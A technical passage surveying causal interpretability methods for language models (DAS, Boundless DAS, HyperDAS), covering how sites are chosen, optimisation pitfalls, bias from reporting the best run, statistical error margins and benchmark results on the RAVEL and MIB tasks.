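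The wording of the prompt helps explain the gap. Counting from zero, the price starts at token 70, and token 75 is the line break after the word "dollars". Tokens 76 to 79 are another line break and most of a heading that introduces the response. By token 75, Alpaca has processed the whole price and both bounds, so it can compare them there. An attention step can then carry the result directly to the end of the prompt, where Alpaca produces its answer.

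An analyst who tried only tokens 76 to 79 would have done 84 runs, across four tokens, seven layers and three seeds, without finding a good alignment. They could reasonably have concluded that Alpaca does not check the price against the lower bound, although the same search succeeds one token earlier. They might also have preferred a worse causal model, because at a site where swaps do nothing useful, the mid-point and bracket models would score about 60% and the boundary models about 50%.

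The coding tutorial *Boundless DAS* (Wu, 2023) repeated the search for the left-boundary variable at layer 15 and token 80, the colon just before the last token. With 8,000 training pairs, the search took 23 minutes and reached an IIA of 96%. Alpaca's accuracy was 92% on the tutorial's questions, compared with 85% in the main experiment, which allows for a higher IIA.

The variable therefore appears in more than one place. In *An Exploration on Voting Mechanisms*, Wu, Du and Pimentel (2023) tested what happens when two of these places hold conflicting values. They swapped the left-boundary variable at tokens 75 and 80 of layer 15 simultaneously, using sources with opposite answers. Alpaca's output tended to follow the earlier token, though they caution that this needs more tests. In the same notebook, they used token 78, in the gap between the two, as a control.

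### When the boundary shrinks to zero

In many runs the boundary moved to zero, so the final swap changed nothing. Wu and colleagues grouped a sample of 100 runs by whether this happened. Where the boundary stayed above zero, the block for one variable shrank to between 5% and 10% of the vector, or roughly 200 to 400 of Alpaca's 4,096 dimensions. IIA in these runs rose early in training and then held steady while the block shrank, so most of the dimensions in the initial block were unnecessary.

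They interpret a boundary of zero as a sign that the site has no significant causal role for the variable. This is reasonable when the site is irrelevant, but in principle a run with an unlucky start could also shrink its boundary to zero before the rotation had aligned with the variable. Once every weight is zero, the network runs on the unaltered base vector whatever the rotation is. The loss then has zero gradient with respect to the rotation, so gradient descent cannot improve the rotation any further.

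The published code suggests another possible reason for the shrinking. The loss in the paper is cross-entropy alone, but Wu's tutorial adds a penalty that grows with the boundary values. Where swaps have no effect on the answer, the block's size does not change the cross-entropy, so the penalty would push the size towards zero. At a good site, the block would shrink until removing another dimension raised the cross-entropy by more than it lowered the penalty. If the main experiment used the same penalty, the figure of 5% to 10% depends partly on the penalty's weight.

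The project's web page, Stanford's *Scaling interpretability with LLMs* (2023), says that the method can rank proposed alignments but cannot support firm conclusions about failed ones. According to the paper, this is because a network might store a variable in a highly non-linear way that no rotation can isolate, and because researchers can test only the causal models they think of.

### Checking the rotation and the prompt

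To test whether the learned directions mattered, Wu and colleagues kept the learned boundaries but replaced the rotation with a random one. IIA fell from 83% to 53%, close to the baseline. The site and size of the swap had not changed, so they could not have produced the high score alone.

The drop is so large because a random subspace captures little of any one direction. If a variable lies along one direction in a d-dimensional space, swapping a random k-dimensional subspace transfers on average only k/d of the difference along that direction. For 5% to 10% of the dimensions, that is 5% to 10% of the difference, which is rarely enough to change the answer. The test confirms that training found special directions, but it doesn't show whether training could find equally special directions in a network that computes no such variable.

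Other tests changed the prompt after training. In one, Wu and colleagues learned an alignment for the left boundary with a fixed bracket of 5.49 to 8.49 dollars, then applied the learned rotation to a bracket of 2.51 to 5.51 dollars. The best IIA was 94% on the original bracket and 95% on the new one. At least across these two brackets, the learned directions therefore carry the result of the comparison rather than a particular price.

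They also put irrelevant text in front of the instruction, such as the headline "Fruitarian Frogs May Be Doing Flowers a Favor". For the two-variable model, the best score stayed between 83% and 85%, compared with 86% originally. The added text shifts every later token, yet the score changed little, so the alignment did not depend on a token's absolute position in the prompt.

In another version, Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". The best score was 83%, but the match weakened at the last token in the top layers. Wu and colleagues take this to mean that Alpaca combines its result with the required output words only at the end. An alignment found close to the output may therefore work for only one wording of the answer.

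### Later uses of learned subspace sizes

Researchers still use Boundless DAS, although they still have to choose the sites themselves. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) used it in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* to study how language models reuse pronouns. In one example, a technician goes by "they", a customer goes by "she", and the model has to choose a pronoun for the technician in the next sentence. The model could retrieve the pronoun linked to the technician, repeat the most recent pronoun, or rely on a stereotype about technicians.

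Trinley and colleagues tested all three explanations on six models with 1 billion to 13 billion parameters. They lowered the temperature from 50 to 0.1, as in the Alpaca experiment. The boundaries determined k, but the team chose the token in advance and used only the position where the model gives its answer. They trained at every second layer and kept the layer with the highest IIA for each model and explanation.

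The best scores ranged from 60% to 100%, and the best layer often differed between explanations. In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the best layer was 12 for remembering the right pronoun, 2 for the stereotype and 6 for the most recent pronoun. The paper gives conflicting locations for the 7-billion-parameter version. Its table of best layers lists 14, 14 and 16 for the same three explanations, while its text lists 8, 0 and 6.

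Their experiments took about 150 hours on A100 processors. For models with 32 billion to 72 billion parameters, they considered a layer search with DAS computationally infeasible. Instead, they picked the layer by swapping full vectors on 200 examples, which requires no training. They do not report the subspace sizes set by the learned boundaries, so their results do not show whether the 5% to 10% found in Alpaca is typical.

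Other researchers have gone back to choosing k themselves. In their 2025 benchmark, Mueller and colleagues treated k as a hyperparameter, which let them avoid training a full rotation.

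## Local optima, starting points and reporting the best run

In both the DAS and the Boundless DAS experiments, the researchers kept the best of three runs with random starting values, because a run can end in a poor local optimum. Geiger and colleagues write in an appendix that the starting values affect which optimum the search finds. They used PyTorch's default initialization and left other methods for later work. Wu and colleagues note that the lowest possible loss corresponds to the best attainable alignment, but a run stuck in a local optimum never reaches it.

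### Many rotations, one subspace

Two runs can return very different matrices and still have found the same alignment, because a swap depends only on the subspace. The language model Gemma 2 2B, for example, has vectors of 2,304 numbers. A rotation of such a vector has d(d − 1)/2 = 2,653,056 free numbers. With k=32, 496 of these only turn the axes inside the subspace and 2,579,856 only turn the axes outside it. Neither changes the swap. What remains is

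k(d − k) = 32 × 2,272 = 72,704 numbers.

The equivalent rotations are harmless because they all give the same loss, but they make it pointless to compare two runs column by column. It is better to sum the squared entries of Q₁ᵀQ₂ and divide by k. The result is 1 if the subspaces are identical and about k/d, here 0.014, if they are unrelated. Two runs with high IIA and little overlap have found different alignments, perhaps because the network stores the variable twice.

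### Why there can be several optima

The DAS loss is not convex, because the swap multiplies entries of Q by each other and the swapped vector then passes through all the remaining layers, which are non-linear. Gradient descent may therefore settle in a local minimum that is worse than the global one, which cannot happen with a convex loss.

A small invented example shows how a run can get trapped. Suppose a vector has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂. The later layers take the larger of x₁ and 0.7x₂, and the network outputs "true" if this signal exceeds 0.9. The base is (0, 0), the source is (1, 1), and the causal model's output after the swap is "true". With k=1, the search learns a single angle, and it lowers the loss by raising the signal.

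| Angle of the swapped direction | Signal after the swap | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | true |
| 22.5° | 1.21 (highest) | true |
| 45° | 1.00 | true |
| 55° | 0.80 | false |
| 67.5° | 0.84 (local peak) | false |
| 90° | 0.70 | false |
| 135° | 0.00 | false |
| 157.5° | 0.50 | false |

A run that starts between 55° and 135° climbs to a signal of 0.84 and stays there, because a small turn in either direction lowers the signal. That range covers 80° out of 180°, so 44% of random starts fail although a good direction exists. With thousands of dimensions, a run has many more ways to escape a local optimum like this one, so the example doesn't show how common they are in real networks.

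### Traps, plateaus and overfitting

A low score after training can have at least three causes, and they call for different remedies.

When the search gets stuck in a local optimum, the loss falls and then levels off at a higher value than runs from other starting points reach. Repeating the search from new starting points helps.

On a plateau, the loss barely moves at all. For one pair and one swapped direction q, the slope that gradient descent follows is

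(Δ·q) g + (g·q) Δ,

where Δ is the source vector minus the base vector, and g measures how the loss responds to small changes in the swapped vector. Both terms are small if q is nearly perpendicular to Δ and to g. In 2,304 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any given vector is typically about 1/48, so the slope at the start is only a few per cent of what it can be elsewhere. More random starts are unlikely to help, since almost all of them are equally far off. Longer training or larger steps might. Optimisers such as Adam enlarge small gradients, but they cannot easily separate a faint slope from the noise between batches. A plateau is also what a researcher would see at a site with no influence on the answer, where g is close to zero whatever the rotation.

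An overfitted rotation scores well on its training pairs, so researchers can detect the overfitting only by testing it on new pairs. Chang and colleagues trained DAS on 200 pairs of multiple-choice questions, which with k=32 leaves about 360 free parameters per pair. Running the search from more starting points doesn't fix overfitting, and can make it worse if the researcher picks the run with the best training score.

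The choice of training pairs can matter a good deal. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) learn a subspace with the same kind of swap as DAS, but train it to reproduce the network's own answer probabilities on the source. They tested it on Gemma 2 2B at one site, for the answer-position variable (which multiple-choice option is correct). IIA was 84.2% when the sources came from the same 108 prompts as the bases, and rose to 89.9% with more varied sources and the same number of training steps. Drawing both bases and sources from all 383 suitable prompts gave 90.8%.

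In Chang and colleagues' results, DAS clearly missed a better subspace for their other variable, the answer-token variable, which is the letter that the model should output. DAS reached 87%, although they trained 260 rotations per experiment (26 layers and ten subspace sizes) and chose the best. Masking reached 94% when it chose among principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. In one experiment, it swapped 246 of these components at layer 23. DAS had also searched layer 23, with k=256, so it could have found a subspace about as good.

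Bad starting points probably don't explain the result, given 260 attempts. Overfitting is more plausible, because masking learns only one number per component and so is less prone to it than a rotation. Training scores near 100% would suggest that the rotations had overfitted, while training scores also around 87% would suggest that gradient descent had stopped too early.

### How much the results vary

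The table shows how much DAS scores varied in two studies from 2026. The ± figures are standard deviations. The third column gives the number of rotations from which the researchers chose the best each time.

| Study and task | Repeats | Rotations to choose from, per variable | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues, equality of two pairs | 10 | 48 | 99.7% ± 0.2 |
| Chang and colleagues, binary addition | 5 | 20 | 99.1% ± 0.7 |
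| Chang and colleagues, answer position | 5 | 260 | 92.2% ± 2.8 |
| Chang and colleagues, answer token | 5 | 260 | 87.0% ± 3.0 |
| Muratore and Mathis, answer position | 3 | 1 | 91.7% ± 0.9 |

The last row comes closest to measuring the effect of the random seed alone, because Muratore and Mathis retrained DAS three times at the same site and tested it on the same 122 pairs. The spread of 0.9 points is about one pair, and their own method varied by the same amount at that site. This is reassuring, but it covers only one site where the search works well, so it does not show how often runs fail at harder ones.

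It also omits the uncertainty from the choice of test pairs. With 122 pairs and a score near 92%, a different random sample would typically shift the result by about 2.5 points. This error is larger here than the variation between runs, but retraining on the same data cannot reveal it.

In Chang and colleagues' experiments, the pairs probably changed with the seed. Their full-vector swaps involve no learning, yet at layer 24 the scores for the answer token ranged from 96.5% to 98.5% across the five seeds. Their test sets had 200 pairs per variable, so sampling error alone would produce a spread of about 1.9 points for the answer position and 2.4 points for the answer token. The measured spreads were only a little higher, at 2.8 and 3.0 points, so most of the variation could come from the pairs rather than from local optima.

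The spread was larger, between 5 and 5.4 points, when they used their method that needs less compute to pick a layer and trained DAS only at that layer. One possible reason is that the method did not always pick the same layer for the answer position. Another is that this version had only ten rotations to choose from, so it had fewer chances to replace a bad run.

It is more worrying that Muratore and Mathis could not reproduce a published DAS result for GPT-2 on the task of identifying who receives something in a sentence. The benchmark of Mueller and colleagues scores this task by squared error, so lower is better. For the variable that records the position of the repeated name, the rerun scored 2.27, close to the published 2.20. For the variable that records which name is repeated, it scored 2.93 instead of 2.08. A random subspace scores 3.69, so the rerun lost about half of the published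 advantage over chance. Muratore and Mathis do not identify the cause, which might be the starting point, a training setting or something else.

There is little evidence on the training settings. Geiger and colleagues used learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002, and Chang and colleagues used 0.001 and 0.01, depending on the task. Neither paper compares several learning rates or several ways of choosing the first rotation at a fixed site. The search could start from the network's own neurons, since de Varda and colleagues found slightly higher correlations for them than for random axes.

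### What three failures prove

Suppose that a good alignment exists at a site and that each run has a 30% chance of finding it. This figure is only an illustration. If the runs are independent, the chance that all three fail is

0.7³ = 0.343, or 34%.

Three failures are therefore weak evidence that the variable is absent. A researcher who started with even odds that the alignment exists, and who assumes that runs always fail when it doesn't, should still give it a probability of about 26%. Reducing the risk of missing an existing alignment to below 5% would take nine runs, or 29 if each run succeeds only 10% of the time.

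Using nine runs per site instead of three would triple the compute for a sweep, so it matters how often a run succeeds. Readers can't work this out from Geiger and colleagues' tables, which give only the best of each three runs. With all three scores, readers could estimate the success rate at sites where an alignment is known to exist and use it to judge failures at other sites.

Reporting the best run is still reasonable when the question is whether a good alignment exists, because one success is enough to show that one does. But it makes scores harder to compare. Muratore and Mathis trained once per site for most of their results, as the benchmark does. If the standard deviation across runs is 0.9 points, the best of three runs will on average score 0.8 points higher than a single run. If it is 3 points, the advantage is 2.5 points, which is enough to reverse the order of two similar methods.

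Which run is best also depends on the measure, since DAS trains on cross-entropy but researchers choose between runs by IIA. On a set of school science questions, Muratore and Mathis compared a subspace trained on the correct answers with one trained on the network's own probabilities. The subspace trained on correct answers had the higher IIA, 71.5% against 70.0%, but the other reproduced the source's answer probabilities much more closely.

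### The best score is too good

Choosing the highest score creates a further problem even if every run succeeds. As a second illustration, suppose that all 26 layers of a network are equally good, with a true IIA of 87%, and that a researcher tests each on 200 pairs. The standard error of each score is

√(0.87 × 0.13 / 200) = 2.4 points.

If all 26 layers have a true accuracy of 87%, some will score higher by luck and others lower. The highest of 26 independent scores is on average about 2 standard errors above the true accuracy, so the "best" layer will appear to reach nearly 92%, almost 5 points too high, even though it is no better than the others. If the researcher uses the same pairs for every layer, the errors will be partly correlated and the bias will be smaller. Using ten times as many independent pairs per layer would reduce the bias from almost 5 points to about 1.5.

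The bias from reporting the best run can change which of two similar methods scores higher, but it cannot explain a large effect. Wu and colleagues trained 273 rotations for each causal model of Alpaca and tested them on 1,000 pairs. If every site had a true score of 50% and they picked the best run on those same pairs, the top score would be about 54.5% by chance. Their best score for the left-boundary variable was 90%.

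Choosing the layer on one set of pairs and testing only that layer on a second set removes the bias. Luck on the first set does not carry over, so in the illustration the chosen layer would again score 87% on average. Chang and colleagues follow this procedure with three separate sets, one to train the rotations, one to choose between them and one for the final score. They also keep each base question in only one set, because a rotation could otherwise score higher on questions already used to train or choose it.

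Testing on a separate final set works only if the score does not influence the search. A researcher who gets a disappointing score, tries another subspace size and tests again is using the final set for selection. The final set also does not make the choice of layer more meaningful. If 26 layers are equally good, the winner is still random, and a new sample of pairs would probably produce a different one.

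### Scores with guarantees

A score on new pairs is unbiased but still uncertain, and researchers often look at the results while a test is running. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, provides error margins for both situations. The simplest applies to a number of pairs n fixed in advance:

margin = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)),

where δ is the accepted risk of error. For 200 pairs and a 5% risk, the margin is 9.6 points in either direction. This is wider than usual because the formula holds for any distribution of scores between 0 and 1.

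When choosing between several candidates, a researcher can divide the risk of error among them, which is called the Bonferroni correction. With 26 layers, each gets a risk of 0.05/26, and the margin grows to 13.2 points. All 26 intervals then hold simultaneously with 95% confidence, so the interval for the chosen layer is also valid. The researcher must fix the rotations before drawing the test pairs because the correction does not cover overfitting during training.

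Repeated checking needs a different correction, because a researcher who looks at the score after every pair and stops when it seems high enough has many chances to be misled by a lucky streak. Asiaee spreads the 5% risk over all possible stopping points. With the simple formula, the margin after 200 pairs is then 19 points, which is too wide for most purposes.

A second construction, based on betting, gives much narrower margins. For each possible true score m, a hypothetical gambler starts with one dollar and bets against m on every test result. If m is correct, the game is fair, and the chance that the gambler ever has 20 dollars is at most 5%. The procedure rules out every m for which the gambler reaches that amount. When results vary little, it rules out wrong values quickly. In one test on a compressed image classifier, 64 samples were enough to certify at least 90% agreement with the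 original, while the simple formula needed 1,141.

Asiaee also allows the test to sample likely failures more often. If one type of pair makes up 20% of the intended test but 50% of the sample, each result of that type is weighted by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The weighted average still estimates the intended score. In the experiments, this was better for finding failures than for certifying good scores, because certifying the same classifier took roughly twice as many samples.

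Any such guarantee holds only for the stated mix of tests. That classifier agreed with the original 99% of the time when each swap replaced about a tenth of the coordinates, but 69% of the time when it replaced about half. A guarantee also applies to a rotation that the search has already found, so it can't be used to tell whether a better one exists.

Asiaee tested the method on image classifiers and on groups of attention heads in GPT-2, but not on DAS. One proposal for future work is to use the error margins during a search to drop poor candidates early and run the remaining tests on the promising ones, which would suit DAS well.

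## Choosing the token and the layer

Restarting a search from a new starting point helps only if the variable is present at the site. In most DAS studies, researchers have chosen the token by assumption and the layer by trying many. HyperDAS learns to choose the token, but nobody has an equally direct way to choose the layer. How researchers summarise scores across layers can also change which method looks best.

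### Separating a city's country from its continent

RAVEL, the benchmark by Huang and colleagues for separating related facts, covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. A city, for example, has a country, continent, language, timezone, latitude and longitude.

Suppose the base is "Paris is in the continent of" and the source is "Tokyo is a large city". Swapping the continent subspace should change the answer from "Europe" to "Asia". The same swap in "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French". The Cause score is the share of swaps that give the targeted attribute its source value, and the Iso score is the share that leave other attributes unchanged. The Disentangle score is the average of the two. A swap that does nothing gets about 0% for Cause and 100% for Iso, so a useful method needs a Disentangle score above 50%.

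Huang and colleagues chose the token in advance, always using the last token of the entity's name. Llama 2 splits "Paris" into two tokens, and the model has processed the whole name only at the second. They tried all 32 layers at this token and reported each method's best score on the test data, which makes every score slightly too high.

DAS reached 56.5% on new entities and 57.3% on new prompt wordings, against 52.2% and 49.8% for masking. Part of the problem was the training objective. Ordinary DAS trains only on pairs where the answer should change, so nothing stops a subspace for the country from carrying the language as well. Multi-task DAS, which the same paper introduced, adds the missing pairs:

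loss = loss on the targeted attribute + average loss on the other attributes.

For the other attributes, the original answer is still correct after the swap. With this change, the scores rose to 60.1% and 65.6% at the same token.

The layer mattered too. Subspaces found for a city's country in the early layers failed on cities outside the training data. From layer 8 the Cause score was fairly high, but the Iso score was only about 50% and did not reach 80% until layer 16. An analyst could therefore use layer 8 to change the country, but would need a layer about twice as deep to do so without changing anything else.

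Huang and colleagues regarded using a single token as a simplification, because an attribute could be spread over several tokens. They expected better methods to search beyond the last token.

### A second network that picks the tokens

HyperDAS, which Sun and colleagues tested on Llama 3 8B, gives this choice to a hypernetwork, a network whose outputs serve as settings for another computation. The analyst still picks the layer, and supplies a base, a source and a description in plain English, such as "the country of a city". With "Vienna is in" as the base and "I love Paris" as the source, the method works like this:

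1. A transformer with eight layers reads the description. It can also attend to Llama's vectors for both inputs, at every layer, and it condenses everything into a single vector e.
2. Using e, the hypernetwork scores every pairing of a base token with a source token at the chosen layer. Each base token can also stay as it is. The scores become weights that add up to 1 for each base token.
3. A small network turns e into a direction v, which determines the subspace to swap.
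4. At each base token, the swap replaces the part of the vector that lies in this subspace with the same part of the weighted source vectors.

In symbols, the hypernetwork first forms a blend for each base token b,

blend(b) = w(b, none) h(b) + Σ w(b, c) h(c),

where c runs over the source tokens, and then applies the usual DAS formula with the blend as the source:

h_new(b) = h(b) + QQᵀ(blend(b) − h(b)).

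Ideally, all the weight for "nna", the last token of "Vienna", goes to "Paris", the other base tokens stay unchanged, and Llama completes the sentence with "France".

The subspace in step 3 has 128 dimensions. HyperDAS learns one set of 128 directions for all attributes and reflects it with the Householder matrix I − 2vvᵀ/(vᵀv), which keeps the directions at right angles to each other. The reflection reverses the component along v and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged. At least 127 of the 128 dimensions can be chosen perpendicular to v, so the reflection changes at most one. The subspaces for any two attributes therefore share at least 126 dimensions, and HyperDAS has to separate a city's country from its language using at most two dimensions and its choice of tokens. The vectors v do cluster by attribute, and those for latitude and longitude are very similar.

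### The training loss and two loopholes

Blending makes the choice of tokens gradual, so gradient descent can adjust it. For the final test, HyperDAS keeps a pairing only if it has the highest weight of any pairing for both its base token and its source token, and then makes a full swap there. More than one pairing can meet this condition, and HyperDAS swapped at more than one token in 53% of cases, whereas multi-task DAS always used one.

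The training loss has two parts:

loss = cross-entropy on RAVEL + λ × sparsity loss.

The cross-entropy covers both kinds of RAVEL pair, those where the answer should change and those where it shouldn't. The sparsity loss discourages HyperDAS from copying one source token into many base tokens. It sums each source token's weights across the base tokens, replaces the total with zero unless it exceeds 1, and averages the results over the source tokens. If "Paris" is copied into three base tokens with weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the total is 2.0 and counts in full. If the weights are 0.9 and 0.05, the total is 0.95 and counts as zero. In the main experiments, λ stayed at zero for the first half of training and then rose steadily to 1.5.

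Sun and colleagues show why the sparsity loss is necessary. They trained HyperDAS on questions about occupations with no sparsity loss, a suitable amount and too much. All three versions had a Disentangle score of about 94% when blending was allowed. Without the sparsity loss, HyperDAS copied the last token of the source's entity into most of the base tokens. With too much, it mixed all the source vectors. Both of these versions failed in the final test, where each source token can go into only one base token and each base token can draw on only one source token. A high score with blended vectors is therefore not evidence that the method has found the right place.

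The other loophole came from the hypernetwork's access to the question. Suppose the description specifies latitude and the base ends with "is a city in the country of". The hypernetwork could detect the mismatch and make no swap, which would give a perfect Iso score without separating latitude from country. To prevent this, Sun and colleagues masked every base token from the mention of the attribute onwards, so HyperDAS can neither read these tokens nor select them.

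### Scores and cost

The table compares HyperDAS with multi-task DAS at the last token of the entity. Sun and colleagues trained a separate hypernetwork for each entity type and used the best layer between 10 and 15 for each method.

| Entity type | Multi-task DAS: Cause | Multi-task DAS: Iso | HyperDAS: Cause | HyperDAS: Iso | Gain in Disentangle score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 55.8% | 77.9% | 70.8% | 93.9% | 15.5 points |
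| Nobel laureate | 56.0% | 93.5% | 55.4% | 95.1% | 0.5 points |
| Occupation | 50.7% | 88.1% | 50.4% | 99.1% | 5.4 points |
| Physical object | 85.0% | 97.9% | 92.7% | 97.2% | 3.5 points |
| Verb | 74.3% | 79.6% | 93.0% | 98.9% | 19.0 points |

The average Disentangle score rose from 76.0% to 84.7%, and almost four fifths of the gain came from cities and verbs. For Nobel laureates and occupations, both DAS and HyperDAS changed the targeted attribute only about half the time. The choice of token probably did not limit DAS in those two categories, unless HyperDAS failed to find a better one.

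A single hypernetwork for all 23 attributes averaged 80.7%, still ahead of multi-task DAS, which needs a separate subspace for each attribute.

HyperDAS took 2.4 times as much computation as multi-task DAS for one pass through the training data for a city's country. Trying tokens one by one would take much more. With ten possible base tokens and ten possible source tokens, an exhaustive search would need a DAS run for each of the 100 pairings. However, HyperDAS does not reduce the number of layers to try. For cities, the team trained it at every second layer, or 16 times, which took as much computation as about 39 DAS runs on one attribute.

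HyperDAS needs 52 GB of memory on top of the 16 GB for Llama, while multi-task DAS needs an extra 4.1 GB per attribute. Training all 23 attributes at once would therefore take 68 GB with HyperDAS and 110 GB with DAS. Training the DAS subspaces one after another would take about 20 GB.

### Reading from one token and writing to another

Sun and colleagues looked at the pairing to which HyperDAS gave the largest weight for each city example at layers 7, 15 and 29. On the source side, HyperDAS nearly always took the value from the city's name. On the base side, its choice changed with depth. At layer 7 the choice was erratic and often fell on unrelated tokens or the beginning-of-text token. At layer 15 it was usually the city's name. At layer 29 it was often punctuation in JSON prompts, or a word such as "is" after the name.

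The team describes the syntax tokens as places "previously unknown to store attributes". If Llama does store a city's country there, HyperDAS has found a location that a search at a fixed token would have missed. This is plausible, since one of the best sites in the Alpaca experiment was a line break, but there are also good reasons to doubt it.

The source token, where the value is read, only has to contain the country, which the city's name can do up to the last layer, but the base token, where the value is written, has to influence the answer through the remaining layers. By layer 29 of 32, the later tokens have probably already received the relevant information from the city's name, so overwriting the name would come too late. The swap would have to be made at a token that the last few layers still use. This would explain why the chosen token changes only on the base side, whether or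 not the punctuation normally contains the country.

The mask may also have pushed HyperDAS towards punctuation. In a prompt such as `{"city": "Paris", "continent": "`, the mask hides everything from the word "continent" onwards, including the final token, where the answer has to end up. The only tokens left after the city's name are quotation marks and a comma.

At layer 7, the vector at the beginning-of-text token is the same for every prompt, because Llama, like Alpaca, processes text from left to right. The vector therefore cannot contain anything about Vienna. A swap there either has no useful effect or puts information in a place where Llama never has it, so it would not help an analyst find where Llama stores the country.

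Sun and colleagues found a similar mismatch within names. For cities with three-token names, HyperDAS took the source value from the last token at least 95% of the time but mostly wrote it to the second-to-last token of the base. They also trained a symmetric version, which must treat a prompt the same way whether it is the base or the source, because they reasoned that a concept should be read from and written to the same place. This version used the last token in both the base and the source. Its average score was only 76.9%, but nearly all of the drop from the unrestricted version came from verbs, where the Disentangle score fell from 96% to 63%. On the other four types it averaged 80.5%, against 81.8% for the unrestricted version and 75.6% for multi-task DAS. Most of the improvement over multi-task DAS on those types therefore did not depend on reading and writing at different places.

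HyperDAS also has a more flexible subspace than DAS, because v can change with each pair of inputs. In a test on cities, the team removed the connections that let the hypernetwork attend to Llama's vectors while it reads the description, so that the subspace depended only on the description. The Disentangle score fell from 82.4% to 76.1%, mostly because of a lower Iso score, but was still 9 points above that of multi-task DAS.

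On balance, the late choices are better evidence of where a swap can still change the answer than of where Llama stores an attribute. Running ordinary DAS at layer 29 with the syntax token as both the base and the source site would test this directly. If Llama stores the country there, DAS should be able to read it from there too.

### Tokens picked by hand, layers tried in turn

The variable-localization track of MIB, by Mueller and colleagues, compares methods on five tasks. For four of them, it tests each method at every layer, on a few tokens chosen by hand. For the fifth, it uses attention heads that earlier research on GPT-2 had identified.

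| Task | Variables | Sites | Subspace size for DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object | Answer position, answer token | Letter of the correct option, last token | 16 for the position, half the vector for the token |
| ARC Easy: multiple-choice science questions for schools | Answer position, answer token | Same as above | Same as above |
| Two-digit addition | Carry | Last token of the second number, last token | 16 |
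| RAVEL, cities only | Country, continent, language | Last token of the city's name, last token | One eighth of the vector |
| Who receives something in a sentence | Position and identity of the repeated name | Four attention heads in GPT-2 | 32 |

The multiple-choice tasks need carefully chosen sources, because the answer-position variable and the answer-token variable normally change together. In an example from Muratore and Mathis, the base has the option letters X, C, P and A, with the second correct, and the source has K, B, Q and D, with the fourth correct. Swapping in the source's answer position should make the network output "A", the base's fourth letter, while swapping in the source's answer token should produce "D", which isn't among the base's options.

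MIB mixes sources like this one with others that change only the position or only the letters. A swap of the answer position that has no effect is scored as correct only when the base and source have the same position. This is true only of the sources that change just the letters, one of the three kinds, so the score is 33%. Muratore and Mathis also got 33% with a random subspace.

The position of the correct option's letter varies between prompts, so the researcher needs the answer key to find it. Mueller and colleagues report that DAS could isolate the answer token in Gemma-2 at nearly every layer. In the first few layers, though, the vector at that position probably contains little more than the letter itself, so swapping it is much like relabelling the option in the prompt. DAS can therefore succeed in these layers before Gemma-2 has computed the answer, because the researcher used the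 answer key to choose the position.

### The average layer and the best layer

MIB reduces all these results to two numbers. It keeps the better token's score at each layer, then reports the average over all layers, with the best layer's score in brackets. For the answer position in Gemma-2 on ARC Easy, DAS gets 76 (88), meaning its IIA averages 76% across layers and reaches 88% at the best layer.

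The table gives more examples in the same format. The last column shows the method by Muratore and Mathis that trains on the network's own answer probabilities.

| Network, task and variable | Random subspace | Full-vector swap | DAS | Trained on the network's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, ARC Easy, answer position | 33 (33) | 43 (74) | 76 (88) | 71 (89) |
| Gemma-2, ARC Easy, answer token | 18 (27) | 63 (100) | 88 (94) | 95 (98) |
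| Llama 3.1, ARC Easy, answer position | 33 (33) | 47 (72) | 74 (84) | 80 (92) |
| Qwen-2.5, object colours, answer position | 33 (33) | 49 (99) | 78 (100) | 75 (100) |

The average across layers and the best-layer score can rank methods differently. In the first row, DAS has the higher average but the lower best-layer score. In the second, a full-vector swap, which needs no training, beats DAS at the best layer, 100% to 94%. Its perfect score is trivial because copying the last token's whole vector at the last layer copies the source's answer. This shows up in the average, since the same swap does badly at most other layers.

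The average across layers has a different flaw. It can include layers where the variable doesn't exist, because the network has to compute the variable first and may discard it after use. Suppose the answer position is present in half of Gemma-2's 26 layers. A perfect method would score 100% in those 13 layers and should score 33% in the others, so its average would be about 67%. A higher average would mean that the method appeared to find the variable in layers where it doesn't exist.

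For the same reason, an average of 76% is a poor guide to how well DAS did at any one layer. It could come from scores of 88% at about 20 layers and 33% at the other six, or from middling scores throughout. It is fair to compare the averages of two methods on the same network, variable and sites, since the layers without the variable lower both averages, but not to compare averages across variables or networks. The average also favours a method flexible enough to produce the right outputs at layers without the variable over one that correctly finds nothing there.

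Keeping only the better token also hides shifts between tokens. In Gemma-2, the answer position is available at the letter of the correct option in the middle layers and at the last token in later layers. Muratore and Mathis found the same shift with their own method. A summary over layers makes this look like one variable staying in place. Plotting each token separately, as both papers do in their appendices, shows the shift.

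The best layer can also depend on the source prompts. In Gemma-2, DAS did well on a city's country at layers 18 and 19 when the source prompts were questions about cities. When they were Wikipedia sentences, the scores were generally lower, and the signal was clearest at the city's name in the middle layers.

All of this takes a lot of training. To test their method on MIB, Muratore and Mathis needed 52 to 96 runs for each combination of network, task and variable that they swept by layer, and 1,188 runs in total.

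### When a layer is between two stages

Both of MIB's scores treat a variable as more or less present at a given layer. A small study of addition suggests that whether it is present can depend on the input. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers X, Y and Z between 1 and 10, which it learned to do perfectly. They then used DAS at each of the 12 layers to look for seven quantities: the three numbers, their three pairwise sums, and the total.

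They did not have to choose a token. Each prompt has six tokens, each represented by a vector of 768 numbers, so they joined the six vectors into one of 4,608 numbers and used DAS to search for a subspace across all of them. With k=256, this means learning about 1.2 million numbers, which is manageable. Joining the vectors works because the prompts are short and all the same length.

Through layer 4, DAS could locate X, Y and Z separately, which suggests that GPT-2 had not yet combined them. At layer 11, it could locate only the total. The scores changed gradually between these layers. X+Y and Z matched the network better than the other partial quantities, but none matched it fully. The better match for X+Y makes sense because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so when it processes Y it can already use X but not Z.

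The total scored 100% at every layer, including those where GPT-2 had apparently not added anything. A subspace that contains X, Y and Z separately can produce this score, because swapping all three has the same effect as swapping their sum. Pîslar and colleagues therefore call this the trivial model. For the same reason, the first layer with a high score for a sum need not be the layer where the network computes it.

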